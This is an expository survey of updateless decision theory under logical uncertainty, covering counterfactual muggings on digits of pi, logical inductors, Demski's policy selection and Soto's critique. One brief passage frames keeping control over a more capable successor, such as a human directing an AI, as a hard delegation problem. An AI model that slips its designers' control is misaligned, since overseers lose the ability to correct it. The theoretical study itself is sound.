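A second way to define Omega's calculation uses the length of proofs. A false premise implies everything, so if the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Omega could use whichever statement has the shorter proof, on the assumption that the shorter proof follows the agent's code and the longer one has to compute the digit first. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows that this can fail. A short proof may start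 from the assumption that the agent acted and conclude that the agent's search for a proof must have succeeded. This inference is valid, but it goes from effect to cause, and a counterfactual is supposed to go from cause to effect.

One can avoid the difficulty by making Omega ignorant too. Suppose that on Monday nobody is able to compute anything about a certain digit, and that by Friday everybody can. On Monday, Omega writes down its probability that the agent will pay 1 dollar on Friday if the digit is odd. On Friday, if the digit turns out to be even, the agent wins 10 dollars with the probability that Omega wrote down. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for the dollar. An agent that Omega is sure will pay expects

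$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 1 = 4.50$$

dollars on Monday, and one that Omega is sure will refuse expects nothing. Omega makes an ordinary forecast under uncertainty here, with no surgery and no impossible world to simulate. The charge that a mugging on a logical coin is meaningless therefore fails as a general claim, though it may be fair against an Omega that already knows the digit.

### Handing control to a later self

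*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the conflict in terms of a "stupid" agent and a "smart" one. The stupid agent can't compute the digit and should pay, while the smart one finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 and should refuse. But if the stupid agent programs the smart one, it will program it to pay.

The smart agent can't just stay ignorant, either. If offered 10 dollars for naming the parity of the digit, it expects 5 dollars from guessing but can get the full 10 by calculating. The stupid agent would want its successor to calculate in that case and pay Omega in the other. With coins and coloured lights, the agent could easily arrange this by writing a policy that assigns an act to each observation.

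Scott Garrabrant, in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), explains why being updateless about mathematics is different from being updateless about observations. In the models where updatelessness is clearly defined, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only from observation. Because it will never become more capable, it can choose a complete policy immediately, and its later selves can follow that policy without thinking. An agent that is still learning mathematics will have later selves who are smarter than it is. It can't store a table of every mathematical result they might reach and the right response to each. It can instead choose a complicated program for them to run, but that means giving control to something more powerful that it doesn't understand.

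Garrabrant groups this problem with others in which a limited agent directs a more capable one, such as a human directing an AI. The limited agent has control at first because it designs the other, but keeping control is difficult. To avoid ever conflicting with its own past, the agent needs a single centre of control that lasts its whole life. The centre must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the late agent must keep using its extra knowledge on the centre's behalf. Suppose the instruction is "pay whenever I would have thought the odds were even". The late agent then has to decide what its younger self would have thought of questions it never considered and might not have understood.

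In one attempt at a solution, described in the workshop notes, the agent assigns probabilities to theories of arithmetic, some of them inconsistent. For example, one theory might add to ordinary arithmetic the claim that the billionth digit of pi is even, and another the claim that it is odd. The participants first tried to build such theories by adding one axiom at a time and rejecting any that led quickly to a contradiction. This procedure could get stuck, because a statement and its negation might both lead to a contradiction. They then tried scoring each theory by how many consistency tests it passed. Under that scoring, standard arithmetic counterfactually implied both its own consistency and its own inconsistency.

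Their third method samples proofs at random from the theories, with a probability that depends on length, and discards the invalid ones. For each program it might run next, the agent looks at the valid proofs that start from "the agent runs this program" and end with a utility, and treats the frequency of each utility as its probability. With a suitable prior, the agent chooses a successor that pays Omega but still calculates the digit when offered a straight bet. However, the notes don't specify how to weight the theories, the agent still has to search for a successor whose inner workings it may be unable to understand, and Garrabrant's problem remains unsolved.

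### Short, medium and long proofs

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* spent a couple of days on the logical coin and came back with a small formal model. The agent can search through all short proofs. The predictor can search through medium ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely, and a short proof is enough to establish that this is so. Working out the coin takes a long proof. Let "true" be the side on which Omega asks for money. The payoffs are then:

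- minus 100 dollars if the coin is true and the agent pays
- 10,000 dollars if the coin is false and the predictor finds a medium proof of "if the coin is true, the agent pays"
- nothing in all other cases

The agent looks for short proofs of how much it gets on each side of the coin if it pays and if it refuses. For each option, it adds the amounts from the two sides, then takes the option with the highest total it has found.

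If the agent pays, the predictor can simulate it and prove that it pays, and therefore that it pays if the coin is true. A short proof can establish all this, so the agent learns that paying yields minus 100 when the coin is true and 10,000 when it is false, a total of 9,900. Refusing could beat this only by yielding 0 when the coin is true and 10,000 when it is false. To award the 10,000, the predictor would need a medium proof that the agent pays if the coin is true. But if the agent refuses, the predictor also has a medium proof that it refuses. Together the two proofs would show that the coin is false, which by assumption no medium proof can do. The agent therefore finds no better total for refusing, and it pays.

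The commenter who built the model was not satisfied with it. We stipulated that the coin is hard, but the agent doesn't know this. For all it can tell, there might be a medium proof that the coin is false. In that case "if the coin is true, the agent pays" would also have a medium proof, because its premise would be refutable, and the predictor would reward the agent whatever it did. To rule this out, the agent would have to show that its formal system contains no contradiction within reach of medium proofs, since a contradiction would make everything provable, including that the coin is false. Short proofs can't show that. The agent therefore pays without having worked out what would happen if it refused. The commenter concluded that an agent too weak to compute the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard, and expected the same trouble for any method of reasoning.

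In reply, another participant asked why the agent should need a proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language and refines them as it computes. It works like a betting market in which simple programs trade in statements and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices can't stay bad forever, because some trader could then win unlimited money, and the market holds only a finite amount. An agent with such beliefs could guess from cryptography, or from long experience with similar problems, that a given coin is hard.

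It wouldn't need to be very confident. Let $h$ be its probability that the coin is too hard for the predictor, and suppose that it still gives the two sides equal odds. Paying is worth 4,950 dollars whether or not the coin is hard. Refusing earns nothing if the coin is hard, but if it is easy the predictor pays out on the winning side regardless, so refusing is worth $5{,}000(1-h)$. Paying is better whenever

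$$4{,}950 > 5{,}000(1-h), \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad h > \tfrac{1}{100}.$$

The other participant said that an agent that can't reach even that much confidence is right to reason as though the coin might be easy. The model's author accepted that logical induction might quickly become confident, in which case the agent could think for a short fixed time, choose a successor program and run it. This seems to me the right conclusion for agents that can hold probabilities, though the problem then becomes how long to think.

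### Looking for an earlier state of ignorance

An agent that uses logical induction might try to go back to what it believed before it knew the digit. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why this doesn't work as it would for a Bayesian. In his example, the agent knows a secret bit, and a predictor that is otherwise much more powerful does not. The agent may take 5 dollars or 10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. The ideal policy is to take the 10 when the bit is 1 and the 5 when it is 0. But an agent that learns from its results will almost always take the 10, because it can't get the large reward when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 it can't control what it would have done had the bit been 0. Poker players face the same problem when the way they play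 a weak hand affects what others infer from their play with a strong one.

A Bayesian agent would choose its policy from the probabilities it had before it learned the bit. A logical inductor has no such prior. Its probabilities change because it has done more computing, and they can't be recovered by conditioning a single starting distribution. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* also points out that on any given day, the traders' explicit beliefs cover only a limited list of statements. A later self that wants to defer to an earlier one therefore needs something it can query about new statements, including ones nobody had thought of at the time.

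Garrabrant mentions universal inductors as a failed attempt to supply the missing prior. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that has not been given any mathematics. It spreads its probability over all infinite strings of ones and zeros, which can represent the answers to a list of mathematical questions. One can then add a theory by conditioning on its theorems. The distribution from before the conditioning is available to go back to, and since it doesn't depend on any theorems, one would expect it to contain no information about pi.

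A universal inductor lacks the kind of uncertainty the mugging requires. It gives more probability to strings that a short program can generate, such as the digits of pi. A string that matched pi for thousands of places and then departed from it would need a longer program. So after seeing enough digits and running for long enough, the inductor gives the correct distant digit a probability close to 1, even if it was given no arithmetic. Its uncertainty is about which theory or sequence it is dealing with, whereas the mugging requires uncertainty about the result of a particular calculation. An inductor stopped early can't predict sufficiently distant digits, but that is because it lacks computing time. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* deliberately uses this kind of uncertainty, with an ordinary logical inductor.

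Surgery on such an agent would also be difficult. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* expects that in the counterfactual where the digit is even, the agent will eventually discover that it is even. For an inductor to do so, Omega would have to alter every trader that computes pi, and some of them may use methods that Omega doesn't recognize. Suppose two inductors are equally sure of the true digit, and each pays only if it still believes in that digit when Omega asks. If only one has disguised its arithmetic, the surgery would miss it and leave its belief intact, so Omega would reward only that one. An agent can fairly object to a game that rewards how it calculates.

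### Whose ignorance counts?

*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* compares a mugging on the trillionth digit of pi with one on the third. Most people who would pay in the first case would keep their money in the second, since they know that pi begins 3.14. But someone who knows six digits today, and might memorize more, has a reason to commit now to paying on the later ones. The post proposes allowing thinking time in proportion to the length of the question, so that the agent pays on distant digits of pi but refuses on anything it can work out almost at once. It is harder to decide what the agent should treat as unknown in an example from *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a bet on whether some large number is prime, because the agent may know any number of rules of thumb for spotting primes. *Coherent Care*, a later essay that defends updateless theories, still lists the question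 of which mathematical truths the prior should contain as one of the main philosophical problems for their adherents.

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* proposed avoiding the question with a deliberately silly offer. Omega says it would have given the agent $100 if the second prime were 4, but only if the agent would have given it $1 otherwise. The second prime is 3, so Omega asks for the dollar.

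Any agent that understands the offer already knows that the second prime isn't 4, and by its own beliefs about arithmetic it should refuse. But this is the participant who wanted the agent to work out how Omega came to pick the bet, so the unknown here is Omega's choice of statement. Let $r$ be the probability, judged before the offer, that Omega's method produces a true statement. If Omega correctly predicts how the agent would respond to a false one, a policy of paying is worth

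$$100r - (1-r),$$

which is positive when $r$ is above 1/101.

Suppose Omega tossed a fair coin to choose between "the second prime is 3" and "the second prime is 4". Then $r$ is one half, and paying is worth 49.50 dollars. This holds even if the agent knows all the arithmetic, because the uncertainty is in the toss. Now suppose Omega searches for complicated false statements and offers the game only on those. Then $r$ is zero and the agent should refuse, even if each statement on its own looks as likely to be true as false. So it can be right to pay on an obviously false statement and to refuse on one that the agent can't decide.

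The participant who had objected to using Omega's probabilities then began to doubt that objection. Omega might imagine the agent in the unlikely world with its beliefs altered so that this world seemed likely. The agent and its altered copy would each control whether the other got a prize, so they might do well to cooperate. But no decision rule can do well in general against someone who edits the agent's beliefs at will, so the participant was inclined to call this game unfair. The participant who made up the offer also changed position, concluding that one probably shouldn't pay on "the second prime is 4" unless Omega is doing some drastic editing of that kind. The two roughly agreed in the end that the agent should use its own probabilities, including its beliefs about how Omega picks statements. If Omega's method is equally likely to pick true and false statements, that can justify paying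 even on "P and not P".

Omega's prior knowledge therefore matters as evidence about its method. A commenter on Nesov's post complained that an Omega that had looked up the 10,000th digit beforehand could take money from the agent whenever it liked. Nesov replied that his Omega isn't trying to win and would have run the game whatever the digit was. If the agent lacks that assurance, let $k$ be its probability, before the offer, that Omega has rigged the terms so that the agent loses. Paying in Nesov's game is then worth $4{,}950(1-k) - 100k$, which makes it the better policy unless $k$ is above about 98 per cent, so ordinary suspicion is no reason to refuse.

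An agent's uncertainty about Omega can sometimes replace uncertainty about mathematics, but not always. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one participant came close to saying that it always can, arguing that if Omega chose fairly, the game is equivalent to one with a coin. Another tested this with an Omega that asks whether a far digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, numbers it derived from our ten fingers and the letters of the word "reward". The first replied that if this was the only reason for the choice, the event should count as random with probability 0.3. But suppose the agent was certain from the start that Omega would use the millionth digit and would pay if it was odd. The agent then has no uncertainty about Omega's choice, so it must either treat the digit itself as unknown or refuse to pay once it has calculated that the digit is even.

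## How much to calculate before fixing a policy

An agent that wants to treat a digit of pi as unknown has to choose its policy before it works the digit out. But it has to do some mathematics first, or it wouldn't understand Omega's offer. In 2017 Abram Demski proposed a compromise called policy selection in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent calculates for a short while and picks a policy using the beliefs it has reached. It then keeps calculating, but uses its later beliefs only as inputs to that policy.

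### The procedure

Suppose an agent can run a logical inductor, the betting market over mathematical statements, for $n$ steps before it has to act. Write $P_n$ for the market's prices after $n$ steps, and let $f$ be a function that grows much more slowly than $n$, such as the logarithm. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for $f(n)$ steps. With a base-2 logarithm, an agent that has a trillion steps available pauses after about 40.
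2. It uses the prices $P_{f(n)}$ to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list, and picks the best. A policy here is a program that takes the later prices $P_n$ as input and returns an act.
3. It runs the inductor up to step $n$, feeds $P_n$ to the chosen program, and performs the act that comes out.

In symbols, with $\Pi_n$ for the list of policies and $\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}$ for expectation under the early prices,

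$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_n}\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}\big[U\mid\text{the agent's policy is }\pi\big],\qquad a_n=\pi_n(P_n).$$

The description above is simplified. The early market may not yet trade in statements about a number as large as $n$, so Demski has it estimate the utility for an unspecified problem of roughly that size. The chosen program can look up the true $n$ later.

The agent occasionally picks a policy at random, at times the early market can't predict. Otherwise an agent offered a choice of 5 or 10 dollars might start out believing that taking the 10 leads to a loss, never take it, and never find out that it was wrong. The list of policies also has to grow slowly. If it grew fast, the agent would tend to pick a policy whose value the market had overestimated. With slow growth, a trader can identify the top candidates and make money by betting against all of them until the estimates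 come down.

Demski argues that policy selection is more than the old idea of an early self writing its own successor, even though a policy can be any program, because the policies that do well in the familiar problems are mostly simple ones that leave the calculation to the market. One of them is the updateful rule, "take the act with the highest expected utility under $P_n$", which only has to compare a few numbers. An agent using policy selection can therefore still act updatefully wherever this looks best from step $f(n)$.

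Demski's follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, compares policy selection with UDT 2, a proposed successor to UDT 1.1 in which the agent decides as it goes how long to think before choosing a program. Policy selection fixes that time in advance, but one of the policies available at step $f(n)$ is to wait and choose later, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. When Paul Christiano asked where policy selection succeeds and UDT 2 fails, Demski couldn't name a problem, but pointed out that only policy selection has a precise definition.

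### Outthinking the predictor

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents, in Gary Drescher's words, a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, where extra computing power seems to hurt the agent that has it. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can run for only $g(n)$ steps, fewer than the agent's $n$, so the agent has time to repeat the predictor's whole calculation before it chooses.

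An updateful agent works out what is in the closed box. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more, so the agent takes both. The predictor is weaker than the agent, but in Demski's version it is good enough that if the agent settles into always taking both boxes over a series of such problems, the predictor eventually predicts this every time. The closed box is then empty, and the agent gets 1,000 dollars.

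Policy selection avoids this if $f(n)$ is small enough compared with $g(n)$. At step $f(n)$ the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, and the predictor has time to reproduce the calculation that selects the agent's policy. The agent therefore believes at that step that the contents of the closed box depend on its policy. It expects a million from "take only the closed box, whatever I calculate later" and a thousand from "take both", so it adopts the first. It may later calculate that the million is there, but its policy doesn't depend on the result.

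The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. Suppose it puts in the million whenever its probability that the agent takes one box is above 95 per cent. The agent can then take both boxes slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, at moments the predictor can't foresee, and expect just under 1,000,050 dollars. If the predictor instead puts in a million times its probability $q$ that the agent takes one box, a policy with that probability earns

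$$1{,}000{,}000\,q+1{,}000\,(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q=1$.

Demski describes a variant in which the prediction determines whether the agent exists. A creator wants flowers planted, reads the agent's code, and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. An agent that selects its policy before it knows whether it exists will plant the flowers. But if the creator has written facts about the agent into its starting assumptions, the agent may be able to infer its own existence before selecting a policy. A slow-growing $f$ can't delay what the agent knows from the start, only what it has to calculate.

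In another problem, XOR blackmail, a reliable predictor sends a letter demanding money if either a rare disaster is about to happen or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An agent that has received the letter and treats its choice as evidence will pay, since paying would mean that there is no disaster. At step $f(n)$, the disaster is equally likely under either policy, so a policy of paying only loses money, and the agent chooses not to pay.

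### Betting on a digit

In the straight bet, which pays 10 dollars for naming the parity of a distant digit of pi, the agent should calculate the answer. At step $f(n)$ it doesn't know the digit, so either guess has an expected value of 5 dollars. The value of another policy, "say whichever parity $P_n$ favours", depends on the probability that the market at step $f(n)$ assigns to $P_n$ favouring the correct one.

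Logical inductors do have this kind of trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) expresses it roughly as

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\phi\mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\big)\gtrsim p.$$

The inductor's current probability for a statement $\phi$, conditional on its later giving $\phi$ a probability above $p$, is about $p$ or more. So suppose an agent expects to be at least 99 per cent sure of one parity or the other by step $n$. It values the policy of calculating until then and naming the parity it favours at about 9.90 dollars or more, so it chooses that policy.

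The formula can fail when it conditions on the exact later probability of a statement about that same probability. An example is a statement that amounts to "my later probability for this statement is below $p$". If the early inductor supposes that the later probability is above $p$, it can tell that the statement is false, and gives it a probability near zero. The parity of a digit doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it, so this exception doesn't affect the bet.

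The agent can also combine the two responses in one policy: name the parity that $P_n$ favours when someone offers a bet, and pay Omega regardless of what $P_n$ implies about the digit. This is what the "stupid" agent in the workshop notes wanted from its smarter successor. As a shortcut, Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings and similar problems at the very beginning and deciding at once to ignore the coin. Demski replied that a newly started inductor's beliefs are too poor for it to recognize such problems. Demski also did not think that facts divide neatly into ones to ignore and ones to use. For example, the same agent should use the digit in the bet and ignore it in the mugging.

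### Too early and too late

Let $s$ be the number of steps an agent needs before its beliefs are sensible enough to choose a policy, and $c$ the number it needs to work out the critical fact, such as Omega's digit or the prediction. Policy selection gives the intended answer when

$$s<f(n)<c.$$

If $f(n)$ is above $c$, the agent already knows the fact when it chooses, so it refuses Omega or takes both boxes. If $f(n)$ is below $s$, the policy could be nearly anything. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs after a short run, as *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out, and the agent keeps a bad policy chosen then, however much it learns afterwards. To be safe, the early beliefs would have to at least reflect their own unreliability, so that the agent would choose to wait. Ideally they would leave room for anything later calculation might show. Nobody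 had found such beliefs when Demski wrote the paper.

The results for policy selection all concern the limit as $n$ grows, and they don't determine which $f$ to use. An agent with a trillion steps stops after about 40 if $f$ is the base-2 logarithm and after about 5 if $f$ is the logarithm of the logarithm. Both functions are acceptable in the limit, but neither 40 nor 5 steps looks like enough to understand Omega. A slower-growing $f$ lets the agent pay on coins that are easier to calculate, but the agent takes longer to reach reasonable policies, and Demski regards this trade-off as real. If $f$ grows without limit, an agent with enough computing time will calculate any given digit before it fixes its policy, so it will refuse to pay on the millionth digit just as it refuses on the third.

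In *Predictable Exploration*, a forerunner of policy selection, Demski suggested that early market states might choose policies about only a few key later beliefs, which would give the early market less to decide. That proposal also left unclear which policies would count as sensible.

Demski doubts that there is a correct moment to stop calculating and fix a policy. Someone outside a decision problem can compare what different agents would earn in it, but an agent inside the problem can't, because it is one particular agent in a fixed situation. The agent can recover something like the outside view by going back to an early state of its beliefs, when its policy still seems open. But each stage of calculation gives a slightly different version of the problem, and there is no particular reason to treat any one of them as the right one.

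In one problem, changing $f$ doesn't help. An agent gets 5 dollars for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing, but if it crosses while choosing its policy at random, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. Crossing deliberately is safe. Suppose that by step $f(n)$ the agent had a proof that crossing earns nothing. It would then cross only at random, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would earn nothing. So if the claim "crossing earns nothing" is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove that this conditional holds. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can also prove the claim. The agent therefore proves that crossing earns nothing, and stays where it is. A slower $f$ only postpones the step at which it finds the proof.

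This failure is plausible but not established. Demski offered the argument as a sketch and had not checked it in detail. Christiano didn't believe it, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial money wanted to cross. Demski thought this trader would lose its money if prices jump to certainty as soon as a proof appears, but conceded that a market whose prices move more gradually might block the proof.

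### Who gains from ignoring a fact

The agent that takes one box in Agent Simulates Predictor ends up richer, while the agent that pays Omega ends up 100 dollars poorer. Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls the first kind of problem all-upside and the second mixed-upside. Against a predictor that foresees the commitment, committing to one box earns 999,000 dollars more than committing to both. The agent can see this without assigning a probability to the digit of pi or anything else, whereas the case for paying Omega depends on the prior.

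A reader objected that in both cases the benefit goes to a different possible self. An agent that has calculated that the closed box is full, and still leaves the visible thousand behind, does seem to be giving up money. The reader's own way of drawing the distinction answers this objection. An agent disposed to take both boxes would never have found the closed box full, so taking both would make its own situation impossible. The agent facing Omega, by contrast, exists whether or not it pays. Demski agreed and added that ruling out possible worlds is definitely an improvement under an all-upside policy, but a gamble under a mixed-upside one.

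An agent could accept only the all-upside cases and refuse counterfactual mugging. This narrower updatelessness is most attractive for mathematical facts, where it is hard to say what the prior is, because it recommends only policies that are good however the probabilities shift. Demski had some sympathy with it, writing that mixed-upside updatelessness "falls apart when we move to logical uncertainty". But in the same comment Demski still wanted an agent that is updateless enough to give Omega the money on a logical coin, which the narrower view rules out, and not so updateless that it fails to understand the game.

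All-upside reasoning also lacks a working procedure. Demski didn't know how to make it fit well with logical induction, and later reported still using the distinction but getting no significant results from it. Policy selection doesn't separate the two kinds of gain, and gets both whenever it chooses the policy at the right time. Demski suggested combining two mechanisms, one that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another with a weaker guarantee for the rest.

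### Choosing which information to use

*Doubts about Updatelessness* records that by May 2018 some of the people working on this had begun to doubt that an agent could be more fully updateless than policy selection allows. Martín Soto, Demski and Alex Appel returned to the problem in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 technical report that Soto lists as a working paper. In a 2024 post, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argued that the difficulty about timing is inherent in the aim of being updateless.

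Soto argues that an agent can't solve this problem by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to act on, because it needs a procedure for choosing. If that procedure depends on the facts, the agent has already lost the strategic benefit of ignoring them. Otherwise, the agent is simply being updateless.

Suppose the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor calculates the prediction and then applies the rule "ignore this result if using it would hurt me". If the million is already in the box, using the result gains the agent another 1,000 dollars, so the rule allows it. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. The rule "ignore all results about the predictor" works, but only if the agent adopts it without looking at the result. The agent is then choosing a policy from its earlier beliefs, and the policy can be only as good as those beliefs.

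Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent has no need to stay ignorant, but thinks the problem is deciding when to let a future act depend on a future fact. More dependence helps the agent respond well in some situations but exposes it to exploitation in others. No rule independent of the agent's beliefs determines which facts are safe to depend on, so agents with different priors will decide differently, and each has to decide in advance. In a comment under *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto grants that it helps if a prior allows for its own gaps, but adds that "eventually your prior needs to end", and expects it to end long before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever.

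I don't think this dilemma counts against policy selection, which openly takes the second option and chooses how to use $P_n$ without looking at $P_n$. But the dilemma explains why $f$ remains a free choice. It is also less severe when an agent can foresee exactly how a fact will be useful. For example, an agent that expects a quiz question about a digit of pi, and nothing else that involves the digit, can plan to use the digit to answer the question and ignore it everywhere else.

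Richard Ngo, commenting on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed adding a level. The agent would run the inductor for $f(f(n))$ steps and use the resulting beliefs to decide how to choose a policy from its beliefs at step $f(n)$. It would then apply that policy at step $n$. The agent with a trillion steps would use its beliefs at step 5 to decide how to choose a policy from its beliefs at step 40. Demski preferred to follow human intuitions about which facts to set aside, because an AI that ignores too much could hand control to beings we don't think exist, and one that ignores too little could miss out on cooperating with distant agents that reason as it does.

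Soto replied that extra levels do help in particular cases, and that the 2023 report had tried some in an appendix. Each level better protects the agent from learning a harmful fact too soon, but also makes its choices depend more on a very early and possibly silly set of beliefs. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because fixing a policy too early means having updated on too little, and fixing it too late means having updated on too much. An agent can know exactly which facts to update on only if it has already thought hard, and so has updated, or was lucky in its prior. Soto recommends studying the human prior and the problems agents actually meet.

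This rules out an $f$ that suits every problem, but many problems may not need one. Understanding an offer about the trillionth digit of pi takes far less calculation than finding the digit, so there are many choices of $f$ between the two. Choosing $f$ is harder for the bet on a large prime, because an agent may well learn to check the last digit before it has sensible beliefs about Omega.

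## Updating on calculations but not on observations

An agent can avoid choosing $f$ by picking its policy using everything it has calculated so far, while still treating its observations only as inputs to that policy. In policy selection, this means setting $f(n)=n$, with $P_n$ now standing for the agent's probabilities after all its calculations but before it updates on any observation.

This agent pays Omega when the coin is ordinary. It can't calculate how the coin fell, so $P_n$ still gives heads a probability of one half, and a policy of paying is still worth 4,950 dollars. If Omega instead uses a digit of pi that the agent has calculated to be even, $P_n$ gives "odd" a probability of about zero, and the agent refuses. In Nesov's version of the game, Omega announces the digit. An agent that has only Omega's word for it has observed the announcement but hasn't calculated the digit, so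 it pays. Strangely, the same agent refuses if it calculates the digit itself before handing over the money.

### The case for letting calculations count

A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* called updating on calculations but not on observations "the natural place to draw the line". The commenter had read the 2023 report by Soto, Demski and Appel and saw the appeal of treating mathematical and empirical ignorance alike, but found being updateless about logic so messy that updating fully on logic seemed better. An agent that updates fully on logic never has to keep relying on beliefs it formed after 40 steps of thought, or work out what it would have done if a digit of pi had been different.

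The commenter's main argument was that this rule never discourages clear thinking. This is true in that the agent never has to act against something it has worked out, but thinking can still cost it money. Suppose Omega will run its game tomorrow on a digit the agent hasn't yet calculated. The agent would pay almost $4,950 to stop itself from calculating it before the game, for the same reason that an updateful agent would pay not to see the coin.

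The commenter also argued that the rule still allows cooperation in the predictor problems that arise in real life. In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees what is in the boxes, so it sets that information aside and leaves the thousand dollars. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone is stranded in the desert, and Omega will drive them to town only if it predicts that they will pay once they get there. If the rescue is worth 1,000 and the fare is 1, a policy of paying is worth 999 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateful agent that finds itself in town sees no reason to pay. An agent that sets aside its observations, including the fact that it is in town, follows the better policy and pays.

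The agent does badly when it can outthink its predictor. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it updates on its calculation of the prediction, so it takes both boxes, as an updateful agent does. The rule therefore does badly on some problems where the better policy has no downside, as well as on counterfactual muggings that use logical coins.

How much this matters depends on how often such problems arise. The commenter couldn't see why muggings on logical coins would be common, and suggested that an agent that expected them could bind itself in advance, for instance by building another agent to play. Soto agreed that the mugging in its original form would be rare, but thought that bargaining between agents might produce equivalent situations. Soto added that the agent would have to choose how to bind itself before it had thought much, and so might choose badly. The commenter replied that binding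 was only a patch and accepted the loss, comparing the agent to one that follows evidential decision theory, often faces transparent Newcomb problems, and has to arrange its commitments from outside. Accepting the loss is reasonable if such losses are rare, but neither of them had an estimate of how rare they are.

### A calculator that is usually right

Nesov devised a problem in which one piece of information is both an observation and evidence about mathematics. On a test, you must state whether $Q$ is even, where $Q$ is a formula for a whole number. The formula is too complicated for you to work out, and you have no reason to favour either answer. You type it into an old calculator that gives the right parity 99 per cent of the time and makes its errors at random. It shows "even", so you write "even" on your sheet.

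Omega then asks you about the situation in which you typed the same formula on the same occasion but the calculator showed "odd". You decide what final answer Omega writes on the test sheet there, regardless of what your counterpart in that situation would have written. Should you tell Omega to write "even"?

Before you use the calculator, the probabilities are:

| | Calculator shows "even" | Calculator shows "odd" |
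|---|---|---|
| $Q$ is even | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| $Q$ is odd | 0.005 | 0.495 |

After seeing "even", an updateful agent assigns a probability of $0.495/0.5 = 0.99$ to $Q$ being even. $Q$ is a fixed number, so its parity is the same in the case where the calculator showed "odd". The updateful agent therefore tells Omega to write "even" and is 99 per cent sure that this is correct.

An agent that judges from the prior adds up the probabilities of the cases in which each plan produces a correct sheet. If both sheets say "even", the total is $0.495+0.005=0.50$. If each sheet matches its own calculator, the total is $0.495+0.495=0.99$. So this agent tells Omega to write "odd", although it has just written "even" on its own sheet.

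Another participant objected that the answer depends on how Omega chooses where to appear. The sum above assumes that Omega appears only when the calculator shows "even". If it instead visits a situation at random and copies the answer displayed there onto every sheet, all the sheets are right with probability 0.99 and all are wrong otherwise. The expected score is 0.99, the same as for leaving the sheets alone. Nesov replied that the problem fixes the display as "even". On either reading, writing "even" on the other sheet is no better than leaving it alone, as judged from the prior.

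An agent that updates only on calculations has not worked out $Q$. It treats the display as an observation, so it tells Omega to write "odd". But the display is also its only evidence about a mathematical fact, and the agent relies on that evidence when it fills in its own sheet.

One reader of the problem observed that a brain is a fallible calculator too. Suppose the agent works out $Q$ in its head, by a method that is right 99 per cent of the time and makes errors at random. It gets "even", and Omega asks about the situation in which it got "odd". The table of probabilities is the same as before. But this time the agent has done a calculation, so it raises its probability that $Q$ is even to 0.99 and tells Omega to write "even". Judged from the prior, that plan scores 0.50, when another plan would have scored 0.99.

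Suppose Omega runs a mugging on the parity of $Q$, and that the calculator and the agent's own arithmetic are each right 99.9 per cent of the time. An agent that used the calculator and saw the losing answer still values a policy of paying at 4,950 dollars. An agent that reached the same answer in its head gives the winning answer a probability of 0.001, as the robot Late did, so it values the policy at minus 89.90 dollars. Only the first agent pays, even though both have equally good evidence about the parity of $Q$.

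### Quine's objection

Soto's first objection to the line was that there is no sharp distinction between computational and empirical information. This objection comes from W. V. Quine, who argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) against dividing truths into those that hold because of what words mean and those that depend on what the world is like. Quine pictured beliefs as a web and held that experience could in principle lead us to revise any of them, even in logic. Soto was unsure whether this problem would matter in practice, and granted for the sake of argument that all the advanced agents we care about would classify information the same way. Soto worried more that other agents might gain by ignoring logical information even if this one did not.

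The commenter answered that the rule doesn't require Quine's distinction. Given a prior over possible universes and a channel for observations, one can define an agent that is updateless about whatever comes through the channel and updates on whatever it computes internally. The calculator's display comes through the channel, so it is an observation, whatever it is about. The commenter also saw no reason for every agent to draw the line in the same place, since they could discuss the edge cases.

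Using the input channel to separate observations from calculations answers the objection that nobody can distinguish them, but it makes the agent's choice depend on where that channel lies. Suppose an engineer takes the calculator from the agent's desk and solders it into the agent's circuits. The chip is as reliable as before, but its results now count as calculations, so the agent stops paying when Omega runs a counterfactual mugging on $Q$. An agent that expects such a mugging would therefore prefer to keep the calculator outside its circuits.

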